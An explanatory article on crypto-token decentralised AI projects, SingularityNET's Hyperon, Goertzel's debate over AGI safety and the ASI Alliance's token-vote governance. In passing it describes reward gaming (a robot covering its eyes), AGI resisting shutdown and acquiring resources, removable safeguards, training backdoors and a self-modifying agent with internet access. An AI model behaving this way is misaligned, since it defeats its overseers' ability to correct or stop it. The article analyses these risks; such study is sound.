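# Crypto tokens, decentralised AI development and the safety of artificial general intelligence

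## What the projects are and what they promise about safety

Decentralised AI projects try to build, run or govern artificial intelligence through many independent parties instead of one company. Most coordinate those parties with a blockchain and pay them in tokens, which people can also trade on exchanges. Several claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, would be less dangerous if it came from such a network than from a large company or a state laboratory.

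Public interest in the tokens rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) cites research that found abnormal gains of up to 41% or more in AI-related tokens within two weeks of the release. The sector is still small. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) estimates that it makes up 1–2% of the value of all crypto-assets, with $3.4 billion of that in a single network, Bittensor.

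### The parts of a token network

In a simple example, a network pays people to run a language model. Somebody with spare graphics processors downloads the model, uses it to answer customers' questions, and earns a fee for each answer. The network keeps its accounts on a *blockchain* rather than with a company. A blockchain is a public record that many computers share and can only add to, with a fixed procedure for agreeing on the next entry. The fee is paid in the network's *token*, a tradable unit whose ownership the blockchain records. A *smart contract*, a program stored on the blockchain that runs when its conditions are met, holds the customer's payment and releases it when the answer arrives.

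In a *permissionless* network, anyone who follows the rules may join as an operator without approval or identification, so one person can pose as many operators. In 2024 fake devices flooded io.net, a marketplace for graphics processors. The network still lists 327,000 registered devices, according to Wu, of which some 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. The usual protection is *staking*, which requires operators to lock up tokens as a deposit before they can take part. If the protocol finds a breach, it automatically confiscates some or all of the deposit, which is called *slashing*.

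Slashing works well for offences that the record proves. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, the computers that add new blocks of entries are called validators, and each must deposit 32 ether, the network's currency. The Ethereum project's *Frequently Asked Questions* says a validator can be slashed only for proposing more than one block for the same slot or for contradicting itself when vouching for blocks. Either act leaves signed evidence, but an operator who promises a large model and secretly answers with a smaller one leaves none. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, points out that a blockchain entry stating that model X received question Y and returned answer Z does not show that X ran at all. Proving that X ran requires either special processors that isolate and certify a computation or cryptographic methods that need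 a great deal of computing.

Running an AI model on the blockchain itself requires every validator to repeat every calculation, so few projects do it. Of the ten AI tokens that Mafrur compared, only Cortex belongs to a network that does. The others use the blockchain for payments, deposits and votes, and run the AI mostly or wholly elsewhere.

Somebody still has to decide which model the network offers and what it pays. Many projects leave this to a *DAO*, a decentralised autonomous organisation, in which smart contracts hold the treasury and the rules, and members vote on changes. The common method is *token-weighted voting*, where each token counts as one vote. Permissionless entry largely explains this. A network that doesn't check identities cannot enforce one vote per person, so it counts tokens, which cost money to accumulate. Allen and colleagues describe the result as inherently plutocratic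 and add that turnout is low and votes are easy to buy. The founders of Nouns DAO can veto a decision, according to Ethereum's guide *What is a DAO?*, and many other DAOs keep a security council that can overturn votes.

The operator in the example could download the model only because its makers had published its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model answers. *Open weights* allow anyone to run a model or alter it, for instance by training away its refusals.

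### Five layers that can be open or closed

"Decentralised" can refer to at least five separate things: who owns the hardware, who trains the model, who holds the weights, who runs the finished model, and who makes decisions about it. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of blockchain-based AI, uses slightly different measures (data, computing, model ownership, incentives and governance) and counts a project as decentralised if it meets some of them. A project can meet this standard while one company still decides everything that matters for safety.

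In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call training *distributed* when the hardware is in many places, as when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres under its own control. They call it *decentralised* only when a community supplies the computing and no central body coordinates it. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect. Its contributors used processors on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections, and synchronised their copies of the model only once every 38 minutes. Even so, Kryś and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised.

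DeepSeek-R1 is open at a different stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it in-house and then published the weights for free. The full model needs about 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors to run, by Allen and colleagues' count. Most people who want to use a large open model at scale therefore depend on a data centre, which a government can find. Kryś and colleagues consider this a real point of intervention, and a network that spread the same work over thousands of owners' machines could remove it.

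In the token projects, decision-making tends to be the least decentralised layer. Allen and colleagues found that governance in AI networks that use or are exploring DAOs concerned the network's technical settings, not the models. At SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, token holders voted but a foundation led the strategy, according to Mafrur. The claim that "the community governs the AI" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which of the five layers the community's votes affect.

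### Four routes to catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or lasting tyranny. There is no agreed list of the ways AI might cause such harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares such lists and finds the categories fairly subjective. For judging decentralisation, it is useful to divide the risks into misalignment, misuse, concentration of power and racing, because who controls the AI could plausibly affect each of them. Organisational carelessness is not a separate category here because it makes all four worse.

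*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues ends its makers or users did not intend. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it covers its eyes. The worry about AGI is that its goal could differ from what people intended in the same way, and that it could also acquire resources and resist shutdown, which help with almost any goal.

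*Misuse* can occur without any fault in the AI, as when the system helps a user make a deadly pathogen.

*Concentration of power* is misuse by the people who control AGI. They could use it to dominate the world if it gives them a decisive advantage over everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts this danger separately from failures of alignment. Solving alignment does not prevent it, because an obedient AGI would also obey a would-be tyrant.

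*Racing* acts through the other three. Developers who fear that a rival will beat them have reason to skip tests or to hand decisions to AI systems that no one yet understands.

Reducing one risk can make another worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests countering malicious use by limiting access to the most dangerous systems. But whoever limits access holds the power that decentralisers worry about, and this conflict comes up in nearly every argument about their projects.

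### The four safety claims

These projects make four main claims about safety: no one can seize the system, governance by many people gives it broader values, openness exposes faults, and financial incentives make bad conduct unprofitable.

The claim that no one can seize the system is about concentration of power. With no owner, there is no chief executive to pressure, and an attacker has to win over many separate parties. According to Ethereum, an attacker needs at least 33% of all staked ether to interfere with the running of its chain, 51% to control the contents of future blocks and over 66% to rewrite history, and stands to lose the stake in the attempt. This is strong protection, but only for the ledger. Someone who buys 51% of the votes in a DAO breaks no rule and so faces no such penalty, and someone who copies open weights needs no majority at all. A system that no one can seize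 may also be one that no one can switch off. This "no-off problem" matters a good deal if the system turns out to be misaligned.

The claim about broader values bears on both misalignment and concentration. Clifton and colleagues, who wrote from inside a decentralised AI project, reason that a model trained on human feedback drifts towards the views of the people who give it, so a more varied group should produce a more representative model. They also compare a DAO with Google, where some 4,000 employees petitioned against work on autonomous warfare in 2018 and persuaded management to give up a military contract. The employees had no vote and management could reverse the decision at any time, whereas members of a DAO could have made it binding.

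There is some evidence that public input changes a model. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project involving Anthropic, members of the public proposed and voted on the principles for training a model. Allen and colleagues report that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. Such voting does not need a token or a blockchain. Token holders are also probably not a broad public. In an informal survey of 422 DAO participants cited by Clifton and colleagues, 79% were men between 20 and 40. The larger problem is that the claim conflates two questions. Voters can decide whose values a model should have, but making the model adopt those values, and keep them as it becomes more capable, is a technical problem that voting can't solve. A DAO could in principle slash the stakes of developers who fail to prove that they trained a model as the members decided, but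 according to Allen and colleagues, methods for proving this lag far behind what the largest models would require.

Openness is meant to help with misalignment by exposing faults. Clifton and colleagues compare it to aviation, where shared accident records have made flying safer over time. Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, expects many independent people probing a public network to catch more faults than one laboratory's testers would. Outside researchers can do more with published weights than with a closed service, but the benefit depends largely on what is open. Allen and colleagues write that a record of a model's training data does not prove that developers used that data, and even exact knowledge of the data would not reveal how the model will behave. Researchers who have the weights still have no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that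 somebody planted during training. People with bad intentions can also use the weights, so openness that helps a little against misalignment may increase the risk of misuse.

The claim about money applies the logic of staking to conduct. Suppose an operator, or an AI agent with its own funds, can gain *G* from a breach, has a deposit *D* at stake, and faces a probability *p* that the protocol detects and proves the breach. The deposit deters a party that cares only about money when *p* × *D* is greater than *G*. *p* is close to one for double-signing on Ethereum, but it may be close to zero for "the model gave dangerous advice", since a smart contract cannot judge that by itself. The formula also leaves out anyone who wants the harm for its own sake, and no deposit can compensate for a mass killing. The claim is therefore most convincing for petty fraud among operators and least convincing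 for catastrophic misuse. It could also apply to misalignment if AI agents respond to penalties as a calculating person would, but that is a large assumption.

None of the four claims addresses the race between developers. A successful open network might weaken the incentive to be first by reducing the reward, or it might add another competitor. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to quickly adopt any advance in decentralised training that proves useful to them, in which case the open projects would speed up the developers they hope to counterbalance.

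### Three questions for every project

These claims can be made specific by asking who can change the system, who can stop it, and what makes its behaviour safe. The power to change it may lie with the token holders, a foundation, the founders with a veto, or whoever holds a copy of the weights. A security council that can halt a network in an emergency is a safeguard against misalignment and misuse, but it also gives control to a small group, so a project can seldom fully provide both an emergency stop and decentralised control. Ownership and voting do not make a system's behaviour safe. Today's safeguards are mostly training that shapes a model's conduct and guardrails that restrict it in use, and Allen and colleagues find that decentralisation does not in itself strengthen either.

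The answers for the network in the running example are not very reassuring. Token holders can change which model the network pays for, and each operator can change the copy on their own machine. If token holders stop the payments, operators can still run their copies. Any safeguards in the model's behaviour came from the developer that trained it before the network existed, and any operator can remove them with further training.

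## SingularityNET and Ben Goertzel's case for decentralised AGI

Ben Goertzel, the mathematician and AI researcher who leads SingularityNET, accepts that anyone with a copy of an ordinary open model can train away its safeguards. He proposes building a different kind of AI and running it on a network that nobody owns. He has wanted to do this since the web appeared in the 1990s, and for almost as long he has argued about AGI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants the world to stop building it. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop, or at least to think harder about safety.

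### From a token sale to Hyperon

SingularityNET launched its token, then called AGI, on Ethereum in 2017 through an initial coin offering, a public sale of newly created tokens. The token was meant to be the currency of a marketplace where people and AI programs could hire AI services. In the May 2026 debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel told the podcaster Liron Shapira that when the token launched, few people took the idea of AI agents paying one another seriously. The project kept some of the tokens, which it can use to pay developers whose code runs on the platform. The token has since merged with those of other projects.

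Hyperon is the AGI design that Goertzel wants to run on this infrastructure. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a largely rewritten version of OpenCog, an earlier AGI framework. Hyperon's designers want it to keep learning while it works, unlike a large language model, whose developer freezes its weights before release. They also want it to hold much of its knowledge as explicit statements in a network called the Atomspace.

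Suppose the Atomspace contains the uncertain statements that a compound blocks a certain enzyme and that blocking this enzyme slows a disease. A module called Probabilistic Logic Networks can infer from them that the compound probably slows the disease, and calculate a confidence level for that conclusion. An engineer can later look up where the conclusion came from. Other modules evolve small programs by trial and selection, or set which parts of the Atomspace get priority at a given moment. The system's common programming language, MeTTa, lets a program rewrite itself.

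Goertzel also expects that Hyperon won't need giant data centres. It can include neural networks, but he wants to train them by predictive coding, in which each part of the network adjusts mainly in response to nearby errors. The standard method, backpropagation, sends error signals back through the whole network, which is hard to do over slow links between scattered machines.

### How far Hyperon has got

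The ASI Alliance, the merged token project, released the Hyperon framework to developers in late 2025. Goertzel announced fast, scalable versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa but said work remained. By May 2026, he told Shapira, the infrastructure basically worked and his team was rebuilding a couple of decades of AGI prototypes on top of it, but nobody had yet scaled up predictive coding.

Goertzel considers the most interesting result so far to be OmegaClaw, an agent that needs only about 200 lines of MeTTa. It gets much of its ability from an ordinary language model and adds symbolic memory and reasoning, so it can recall what it did last week and why. If a user suggests a better way for it to remember or reason, it can rewrite its own code during the conversation. Sometimes it breaks itself this way, or misreads a request and does the wrong thing. The team now has it test changes on a clone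 first.

In May this agent did not yet have the compassionate goal system on which much of Goertzel's safety case depends. He expected to add one by the end of the summer and start alignment experiments in the autumn. He expected the project's own blockchain, ASI Chain, to follow towards the end of the year. The agent was already modifying itself with open access to the internet, which he considers a large part of what makes it interesting. He thinks it is too weak to be dangerous, except in the ways that an ordinary language model already is.

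Goertzel wrote later in 2026 that his team was "not far" from systems that would beat the big companies' language models in key practical ways, so it had presumably not built them yet. Meanwhile, the companies had made substantial progress. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test puts an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions. Goertzel has long held that scaling up language models will not produce AGI. If he is wrong, or if a system built mostly around a language model reaches AGI before Hyperon does, the first AGI will have an architecture he considers opaque, and his case for Hyperon won't apply to it.

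### The argument in five steps

Goertzel's 2025 essay is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that year. His argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI will not be a random mind. People will build it, start it off with some version of human values and give it the purpose of serving at least some of them.
2. Intelligence and values go together in practice, even if a brilliant mind with terrible values is possible in theory.
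3. An AGI's architecture, its ownership and its early uses will shape its effect on the world.
4. If thousands or millions of varied people contribute to AGI and govern it, it is far less likely to have narrow, destructive goals.
5. Decentralised AGI is therefore "technically safer", for reasons similar to those that often make open-source software safer than closed software.

He offers this as the better bet and does not guarantee that it will work.

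### Why deliberate design may not be enough

Goertzel's point about random minds is a reply to an old argument, which he attributes to Yudkowsky's circle, that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. He is right to set that argument aside, because nobody will draw a mind at random. But a developer can choose carefully and still get the wrong goal, as the designers of the cleaning robot that covers its eyes did.

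Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger comes from how superintelligence is built. Their claim covers any company or group that builds it with anything like current techniques, a condition that a commenter on Goertzel's reply complained he had left out. Developers currently train a model by adjusting billions of weights until its outputs score well. They do not specify the model's goals directly and cannot reliably identify them afterwards. Several different goals might produce equally good scores in training but lead to very different behaviour once the system has more power. On this account, a cooperative of a million people that trained a superintelligence this way would run the same risk as a company.

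Goertzel replies that Yudkowsky and Soares jump from "we cannot rule out extinction" to "extinction is nearly certain", and he is entitled to ask for the missing steps. He also says he isn't using the method they criticise. He calls a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, pretty much a black box, whose goals people have to infer from its behaviour. On that point he is closer to his opponents than the tone of the exchange suggests, but he denies that Hyperon would have the same defect.

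Goertzel compares the remaining work to raising children. He told Shapira that a random child might not love him, but that his own children are not random, and he raised three of them into kind adults. Shapira replied that it was hard to tell how much of their kindness was built in. Goertzel agreed that children are born with a capacity for compassion, which a loving upbringing brings out, and said that engineers would have to give an AGI something equivalent. He thinks this is about as hard as other major engineering projects. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that, and an agent that still had no developed goal system in May 2026 can't settle the disagreement.

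### Intelligence and good values

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Goertzel called it "very dishonest and misleading" in the debate. But when Shapira distinguished between possible versions of the thesis, Goertzel accepted that a highly intelligent mind with distasteful values could probably exist. He was less sure that such minds make up a large share of possible minds, and said the important question is which minds people will build. This is a fair objection to treating the thesis as a forecast, but it gives no reason to expect that the minds people build will have good values.

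As evidence that intelligence tends to bring kindness, Goertzel points to animals and language models. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to show more compassion, and people extend compassion further than most other mammals. But mammals also nurse their young, and many live in groups, which could explain the compassion just as well. Goertzel's own later writing supports that explanation. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) traces many of the traits people call good to group selection, the advantage a tribe gains from members who make sacrifices for it. An AI has no such ancestry, so its training would have to supply a substitute.

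Goertzel observes that training can influence language models' behaviour, which suggests that people can teach values to a machine. But the same techniques can also teach other values or remove good ones. If good values came with intelligence, removing them should make a model noticeably less capable, yet Goertzel considers copies altered in this way dangerous because they stay capable.

Goertzel also says he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that an AGI which starts out compassionate, and has the right design, will probably stay compassionate as it modifies itself. Roughly, a sufficiently powerful system can simulate a change to its own code and reject the change if it would violate its goals. Stable goals are then a fixed point of self-modification, meaning that a round of it leaves them unchanged. But this reasoning seems to work equally well for cruel goals. Shapira, in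 *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, agrees that goals eventually tend to become stable, but expects an AGI to settle on bad ones because nobody has a method for making it settle on good ones. Goertzel has looked for an argument that a nasty AGI would become kind, but admits he has not convinced himself.

His result also applies only to a system with a great deal of computing power. It does not cover an AGI that has only just reached human level, because such a system cannot model itself well enough to check its own changes. Goertzel expects an AGI at that level to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months. His result therefore offers the least help during the period he considers most dangerous, the passage from AGI to superintelligence.

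### What a change of owners can change

Training uses data, a measure of success and an algorithm to produce a model's weights. Spreading ownership can change the result only if it leads people to choose these inputs differently. If a company and a million token holders chose the same data, measure and algorithm, they would get the same kind of model, with the same chance that it had learned a goal neither of them wanted.

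A company answers to its shareholders and an army to its government. Goertzel describes a decentralised network's objective as a blend of its participants' aims, which he thinks is structurally closer to general welfare. This is a reasonable argument that decentralisation reduces the risk of tyranny, since an AGI that many people direct is less likely to serve one of them against the rest, but it depends on who the participants are. Goertzel concedes that large holders can capture a network where votes are weighted by stake. He wants ASI Chain to give weight to reputation and to put constitutional limits on what the collective may do, but he describes capture as an unsolved problem. The work also still depends on a small core group. Goertzel is setting up OpenBGI, an organisation with a for-profit and a non-profit arm, to develop Hyperon further, and expects it to become the biggest user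 of SingularityNET's network.

Broad ownership could also give developers more time for safety if it freed them from the race for profit. Goertzel's answers to Shapira give this idea little support, because the head of any frontier laboratory could have given the same ones. Shapira asked whether he would turn a dial that doubled the speed of every AI developer, and Goertzel said yes, because he believes his team will reach AGI first. Shapira also asked when the project would start to give up some capability for better alignment, and Goertzel replied that it had not reached that point. He may be right that a weak agent doesn't yet call for such sacrifices.

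Early uses are even harder for an open network to control. Goertzel wants a young AGI to learn from work in education, healthcare and science. A single owner can insist on that, but a permissionless network lets its customers decide. Goertzel makes a similar point against OpenAI's promise to favour defensive uses of AI, arguing that a system's deployer, not its trainer, determines what it does.

### The comparison with open-source software

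A programmer who finds a security hole in an open-source program can identify the lines that cause it, correct them and send the fix to everyone who uses the program. Heartbleed, a flaw in an open-source library that encrypted much of the web's traffic, went unnoticed for about two years until 2014, but the fix took only a few lines of code.

Published weights are open in a much weaker sense than source code, because a dangerous behaviour can't be located in a particular line. Even outsiders who discover one can seldom trace it fully to its cause. The usual remedy is more training, which may suppress the behaviour in the cases that developers test and leave it in others. Getting people to adopt the corrected model is also a problem. The owner of a vulnerable web server wants the corrected version because attackers will otherwise break in, but somebody who wants a model without safeguards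 has good reason to keep the faulty one.

By 2026 Goertzel had largely accepted this for ordinary models. He describes an uncoordinated swarm of opaque open-weight models as hard to observe and exposed to bad actors, and he denies that decentralisation is automatically safe. He now defends Hyperon running on ASI Chain, where people could read the chains of inference and query the system's knowledge. The comparison with software fits such a system much better. This claim is narrower than the one he made in 2025, and it does not support a project that trains a conventional language model and publishes the weights.

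Even Hyperon may be less readable than it sounds. OmegaClaw currently relies on an opaque, conventional language model for much of what it does. A person can easily follow ten steps of inference but might not be able to follow ten billion, especially when the system keeps rewriting the programs that perform them. Readable reasoning also doesn't require a token, since a single company could run Hyperon and open it to auditors.

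### Making the network hard to copy

Goertzel's 2026 argument depends on seven conditions he calls hinges: whether AGI needs giant computers, whether people can see what it is doing, how suddenly it improves, whether someone can copy it, whether the main network stays ahead of the copies, whether AI favours attack or defence, and whether those in charge are well-meaning and competent. He calls copying the crux. A network's participants govern only the network, so whoever holds a copy controls it.

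The risk of catastrophic misuse rises with the number of independent holders, even if the average holder is decent. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using a copy for a catastrophic purpose, the chance that at least one of *n* holders does so is 1 − 0.999^*n*. For a thousand holders, this is about 63%.

Goertzel initially replied that a copy would lose the shared knowledge, cooperating agents and steady improvement that make the network powerful. *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* adds a technical barrier that he calls cryptographic laterality. He argues that the most valuable part of Hyperon's reasoning is its learned skill of choosing which inference to make next. He would split the controller that makes this choice into encrypted shares on many machines. To choose each step, the machines would use secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together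 without revealing their shares to one another. They would release only the next step, so no machine would ever hold a complete controller that a thief could steal.

The goal is to ensure that whatever an attacker could extract with a given budget and in a given time is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, though the whole network could be far more capable. Goertzel acknowledges that an attacker could watch the network's outputs for a long time and train an imitation, or run enough fake participants to form an approved group. A single debugging log could expose the controller. Protection would also be weakest at the start, before the network had much worth protecting. In biology, even a poor copy might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and he wonders whether an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network could help terrorists make a bioweapon.

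Goertzel acknowledges that this plan would not stop authorised participants from misusing the network. It also would not help if the network as a whole had the wrong goals. One of his main reasons for preferring Hyperon is that anyone should be able to inspect the system's reasoning, but under this plan the controller, which selects what the system reasons about next, would exist nowhere in readable form. He proposes audit records and proofs that disclose selected facts about the hidden data. It is an open question whether those would let an outsider notice a dangerous change in the controller.

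### The argument over slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow frontier AI development. *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Qubit, explains that he wanted them to take enough time to make their models safe, with independent evaluators to check, but did not ask them to stop training models. He committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Democratic countries would then coordinate their standards. Agreement with China, about which Amodei was sceptical, would come last. He feared a Chinese lead, so he wanted to slow down only as far as the American companies' advantage allowed, and to protect that advantage by keeping advanced chips out of China.

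Two days later Goertzel replied that much of this was reasonable, since developers were not being careful enough and the risks were real. But he saw sincere worry mixed with self-interest and "a particular flavor of elitism". In his theory, any person, company or country can fall into evil when rivalry pushes it towards grandiosity or excessive self-protection, and he says this has happened to him more than once. He therefore distrusts the idea that safety depends on getting AGI into the right hands.

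This is a good reason to doubt what Amodei says about his motives, but it does not show that a slowdown would fail. Outside evaluators are useful because a company's account of itself is unreliable. People who hold a tradable token also compete for money, so the diagnosis applies to them too.

Goertzel had made a more practical objection earlier in the year, when Anthropic proposed to keep open the option of a pause. He argued that inspectors can verify a pause only if advanced AI needs large, identifiable data centres. If AGI can run on scattered ordinary machines, they have no obvious sites to inspect. He added that arms control is a poor model because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, makes a country richer. The hardware objection depends on Hyperon or something like it succeeding, because frontier companies still train their models in large data centres. Goertzel wants to make those data centres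 unnecessary, and if he succeeds, his own project will have helped to make a pause unenforceable.

His deeper fear is about who would control AGI. Goertzel predicted in 2025 that alarm about AGI would either drive the work underground, to the least scrupulous developers, or lead to regulation that hands control to a small elite. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) had already responded to a suggestion, which he attributes to Bostrom, that governments might restrict advanced AI to a small set of approved researchers. In July 2026 he told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Безработица и голод*, that the race had become an oligopoly of data and computing power. He doesn't expect a benevolent world government to take over, so he sees a choice between many groups with their own AGIs and a few rulers who each control one. Not everyone around SingularityNET shares his impatience with warnings.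 After its 2025 summit in Istanbul, the futurist David Wood concluded in *An audacious singularity analogy* (2025) that people must hear about the real dangers if the outcome is to be good.

Amodei's plan gives some basis for the fear of an elite, since it would leave today's leading American companies in front and he asks governments to defend their lead. But a slowdown that applied only to the largest training runs could have the opposite effect, because smaller open projects would have time to catch up. A design that needs no giant data centre would be among the first to benefit.

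## The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance: a merger governed by token vote

In March 2024 SingularityNET agreed to merge its token with those of Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. Fetch.ai builds software agents that do business for their users, and runs a blockchain for those agents. Ocean Protocol offered a marketplace for data. The three projects named their partnership the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, after AI that would far exceed human ability. Token holders make some of the alliance's decisions in token-weighted votes on Fetch.ai's blockchain, which leave a public record of the results.

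### The 2024 agreement

Fetch.ai's token, FET, became the common currency. According to the joint press release, carried in ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), each SingularityNET token, by then called AGIX, converts into 0.433350 of the new token, and each OCEAN into 0.433226. The three tokens were together worth $7.6 billion on 26 March 2024, valuing every token that could ever exist at that day's price.

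Fetch.ai planned to create 1.48 billion new tokens, according to its announcement, *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024). AGIX holders would get 867 million of them and OCEAN holders 611 million. This would bring the total supply to 2.63 billion and leave existing FET holders with about 44%. The founders meant to rename the token ASI, but most exchanges still list it as FET.

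The foundations behind the tokens remained separate. They kept their own legal identities, leaders, staff and treasuries, and stayed "free to do as they like". A governing council would run the Alliance, with Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon from Ocean. The Alliance's members also appoint the directors of a company, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd. CUDOS, a distributed computing network, became the fourth member in September 2024, as the Alliance announced in *CUDOS Accepted into Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Following Community Vote* (2024).

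The founders said a lot about who should own superintelligence but very little about how to make it safe. Goertzel said in the press release that no party with "biased interests" should own or control AGI. Fetch.ai's announcement lists three core tenets, which are to create decentralised superintelligence that benefits humanity, to build useful products in the meantime, and to secure enough computing power. Neither document mentions misalignment, tests for dangerous abilities, or conditions under which the Alliance would hold back a model or shut one down. Goertzel did include a neural-symbolic AGI among the goals, but he recommended it for its reasoning and creativity, not for the readable inference on which his safety case now depends. The press release also promotes the merger as a step that "accelerates the race" to AGI, which is hard to reconcile with concern about racing.

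### How a vote works on the Fetch chain

According to Fetch.ai's documentation page *Governance*, any FET holder can submit a proposal, but voting starts only when holders have put up a minimum deposit, to which anyone can contribute. Each merger proposal carried a deposit of 2,048 FET, worth about $6,000 when the founders announced the merger.

Voting then lasts five days, and only staked tokens count. A holder can stake by running a validator or by delegating tokens to someone else's validator. The choices are Yes, No, NoWithVeto and Abstain. Leaving abstentions aside, a proposal passes if more than half the votes are Yes and less than a third are NoWithVeto. Turnout must also reach a quorum of 40% of staked tokens. The voting period used to be 14 days. Stakers shortened it in a 2022 vote with a turnout of 40.82%, according to Valopers' *FIP-001* (2022), a page on a site that displays the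 chain's voting records.

The chain runs on software from Cosmos, a toolkit for building blockchains. Under the rules in Cosmos' *Concepts*, a holder who delegates tokens to a validator and does not vote inherits the validator's vote. A validator therefore votes with its own tokens and those of every delegator who does not vote. Before the merger votes, Fetch.ai told holders in *Participating in Upcoming Governance Proposal* that they did not need to do anything if they agreed with their validator. Published turnout includes inherited votes, so it overstates how many holders made a choice.

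### What the votes have decided

Fetch stakers approved the merger in April 2024. Valopers' *ASI-01* (2024) shows 247 million FET in favour and fewer than half a million against, on a turnout of 44.81%. That turnout implies that about 552 million FET were staked, a little under half of all FET at the time, so the Yes votes came to about 21% of all FET. Turnout was almost the same for the proposals to bring in AGIX (43.79%; Valopers' *ASI-02*, 2024) and OCEAN (43.74%; Valopers' *ASI-03*, 2024).

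The founders had promised that all three projects would put the merger to their communities. When Fetch.ai announced the result in *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), it named only its own community and SingularityNET's as having voted. Speaking for Ocean, Pon said he was glad that both had approved it.

All three proposals on the Fetch chain were text proposals, which the documentation describes as a way to get participants' opinions. The chain does not carry out text proposals automatically, so people at the foundations had to act on the result, and they had already agreed to the merger among themselves. The other two types of proposal take effect directly, but they can only change a setting or the blockchain's software.

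Later votes have had similar subjects. Fetch.ai's *Finalizing the Integration of CUDOS into Fetch.ai's Mainnet and the ASI Alliance* explains that Proposal 31 covered the merger with CUDOS and Proposal 33 covered the software upgrade to complete it. *Fetch.ai Mainnet Upgrade* (2025) describes Proposal 35, which was for a maintenance release with security improvements. The ASI Alliance's *Archive* of announcements contains two governance proposals, one to absorb CUDOS and one to absorb Paal, another token project.

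None of these votes was about the safety of an AI model. Fetch.ai offers a language model, ASI:One Mini, but stakers did not decide which models to train, what tests a model must pass or when to withdraw one. They could raise such a question in a text proposal, but the result would not be binding. A 2026 disclosure filing on Fetch.ai, published by the crypto news and data company Blockworks, cites no public source that gives token holders a right to direct the organisations behind the network, draw on the treasury or share in revenue.

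In November 2026, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission drew a similar distinction, taking the view that token holders who vote do not automatically control a network (Daodu, 2026, *SEC Staff Says Token Holders Who Vote Don't Automatically Control a Network*). They were interpreting financial rules, but their view fits the Alliance well.

### Ocean's exit

Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and resigned from the Alliance on 9 October 2025. It wanted its own funding and control over its token's supply, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Forkast adds that Ocean publicly blamed pressure from Fetch.ai to convert tokens.

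The quarrel that followed concerned some 700 million OCEAN set aside for community rewards. The Alliance gave its version in an open note, *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*. In 2023 Ocean had put 719 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, in a wallet that several keyholders controlled jointly, "for community incentives". The three founding members repeated that purpose in a joint paper in April 2024. In June 2025 oceanDAO, the body that held the tokens, moved its assets to Ocean Expeditions, a Cayman Islands entity with Pon as its only director. On 1 July, 661 million OCEAN were converted into 286 million FET.

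Bubblemaps, a blockchain analytics firm, found that nearly 270 million FET, worth about $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private dealer by 14 October, according to Unchained's *Ocean Protocol Accused of Dumping $120 Million in Fetch.ai Tokens*. Sheikh accused Ocean of taking tokens that belonged to the community and offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify oceanDAO's keyholders.

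*Ocean Protocol Rejects $100 Million Token Theft Claims After ASI Alliance Exit* reports that Ocean called the accusations "false, misleading, and libelous". In a post collected in Bubblemaps' *Ocean Protocol FET Dump* (2025), Ocean argued that oceanDAO was never a party to the merger agreement and that Ocean Expeditions owned the tokens. According to the Alliance's summary, Ocean also said it had raised only about $22.4 million. Tokens sent to an exchange are not necessarily sold, which might explain part of the gap between the figures. Blockchain records show when and where the tokens moved, but not whether the people who moved them had the right to.

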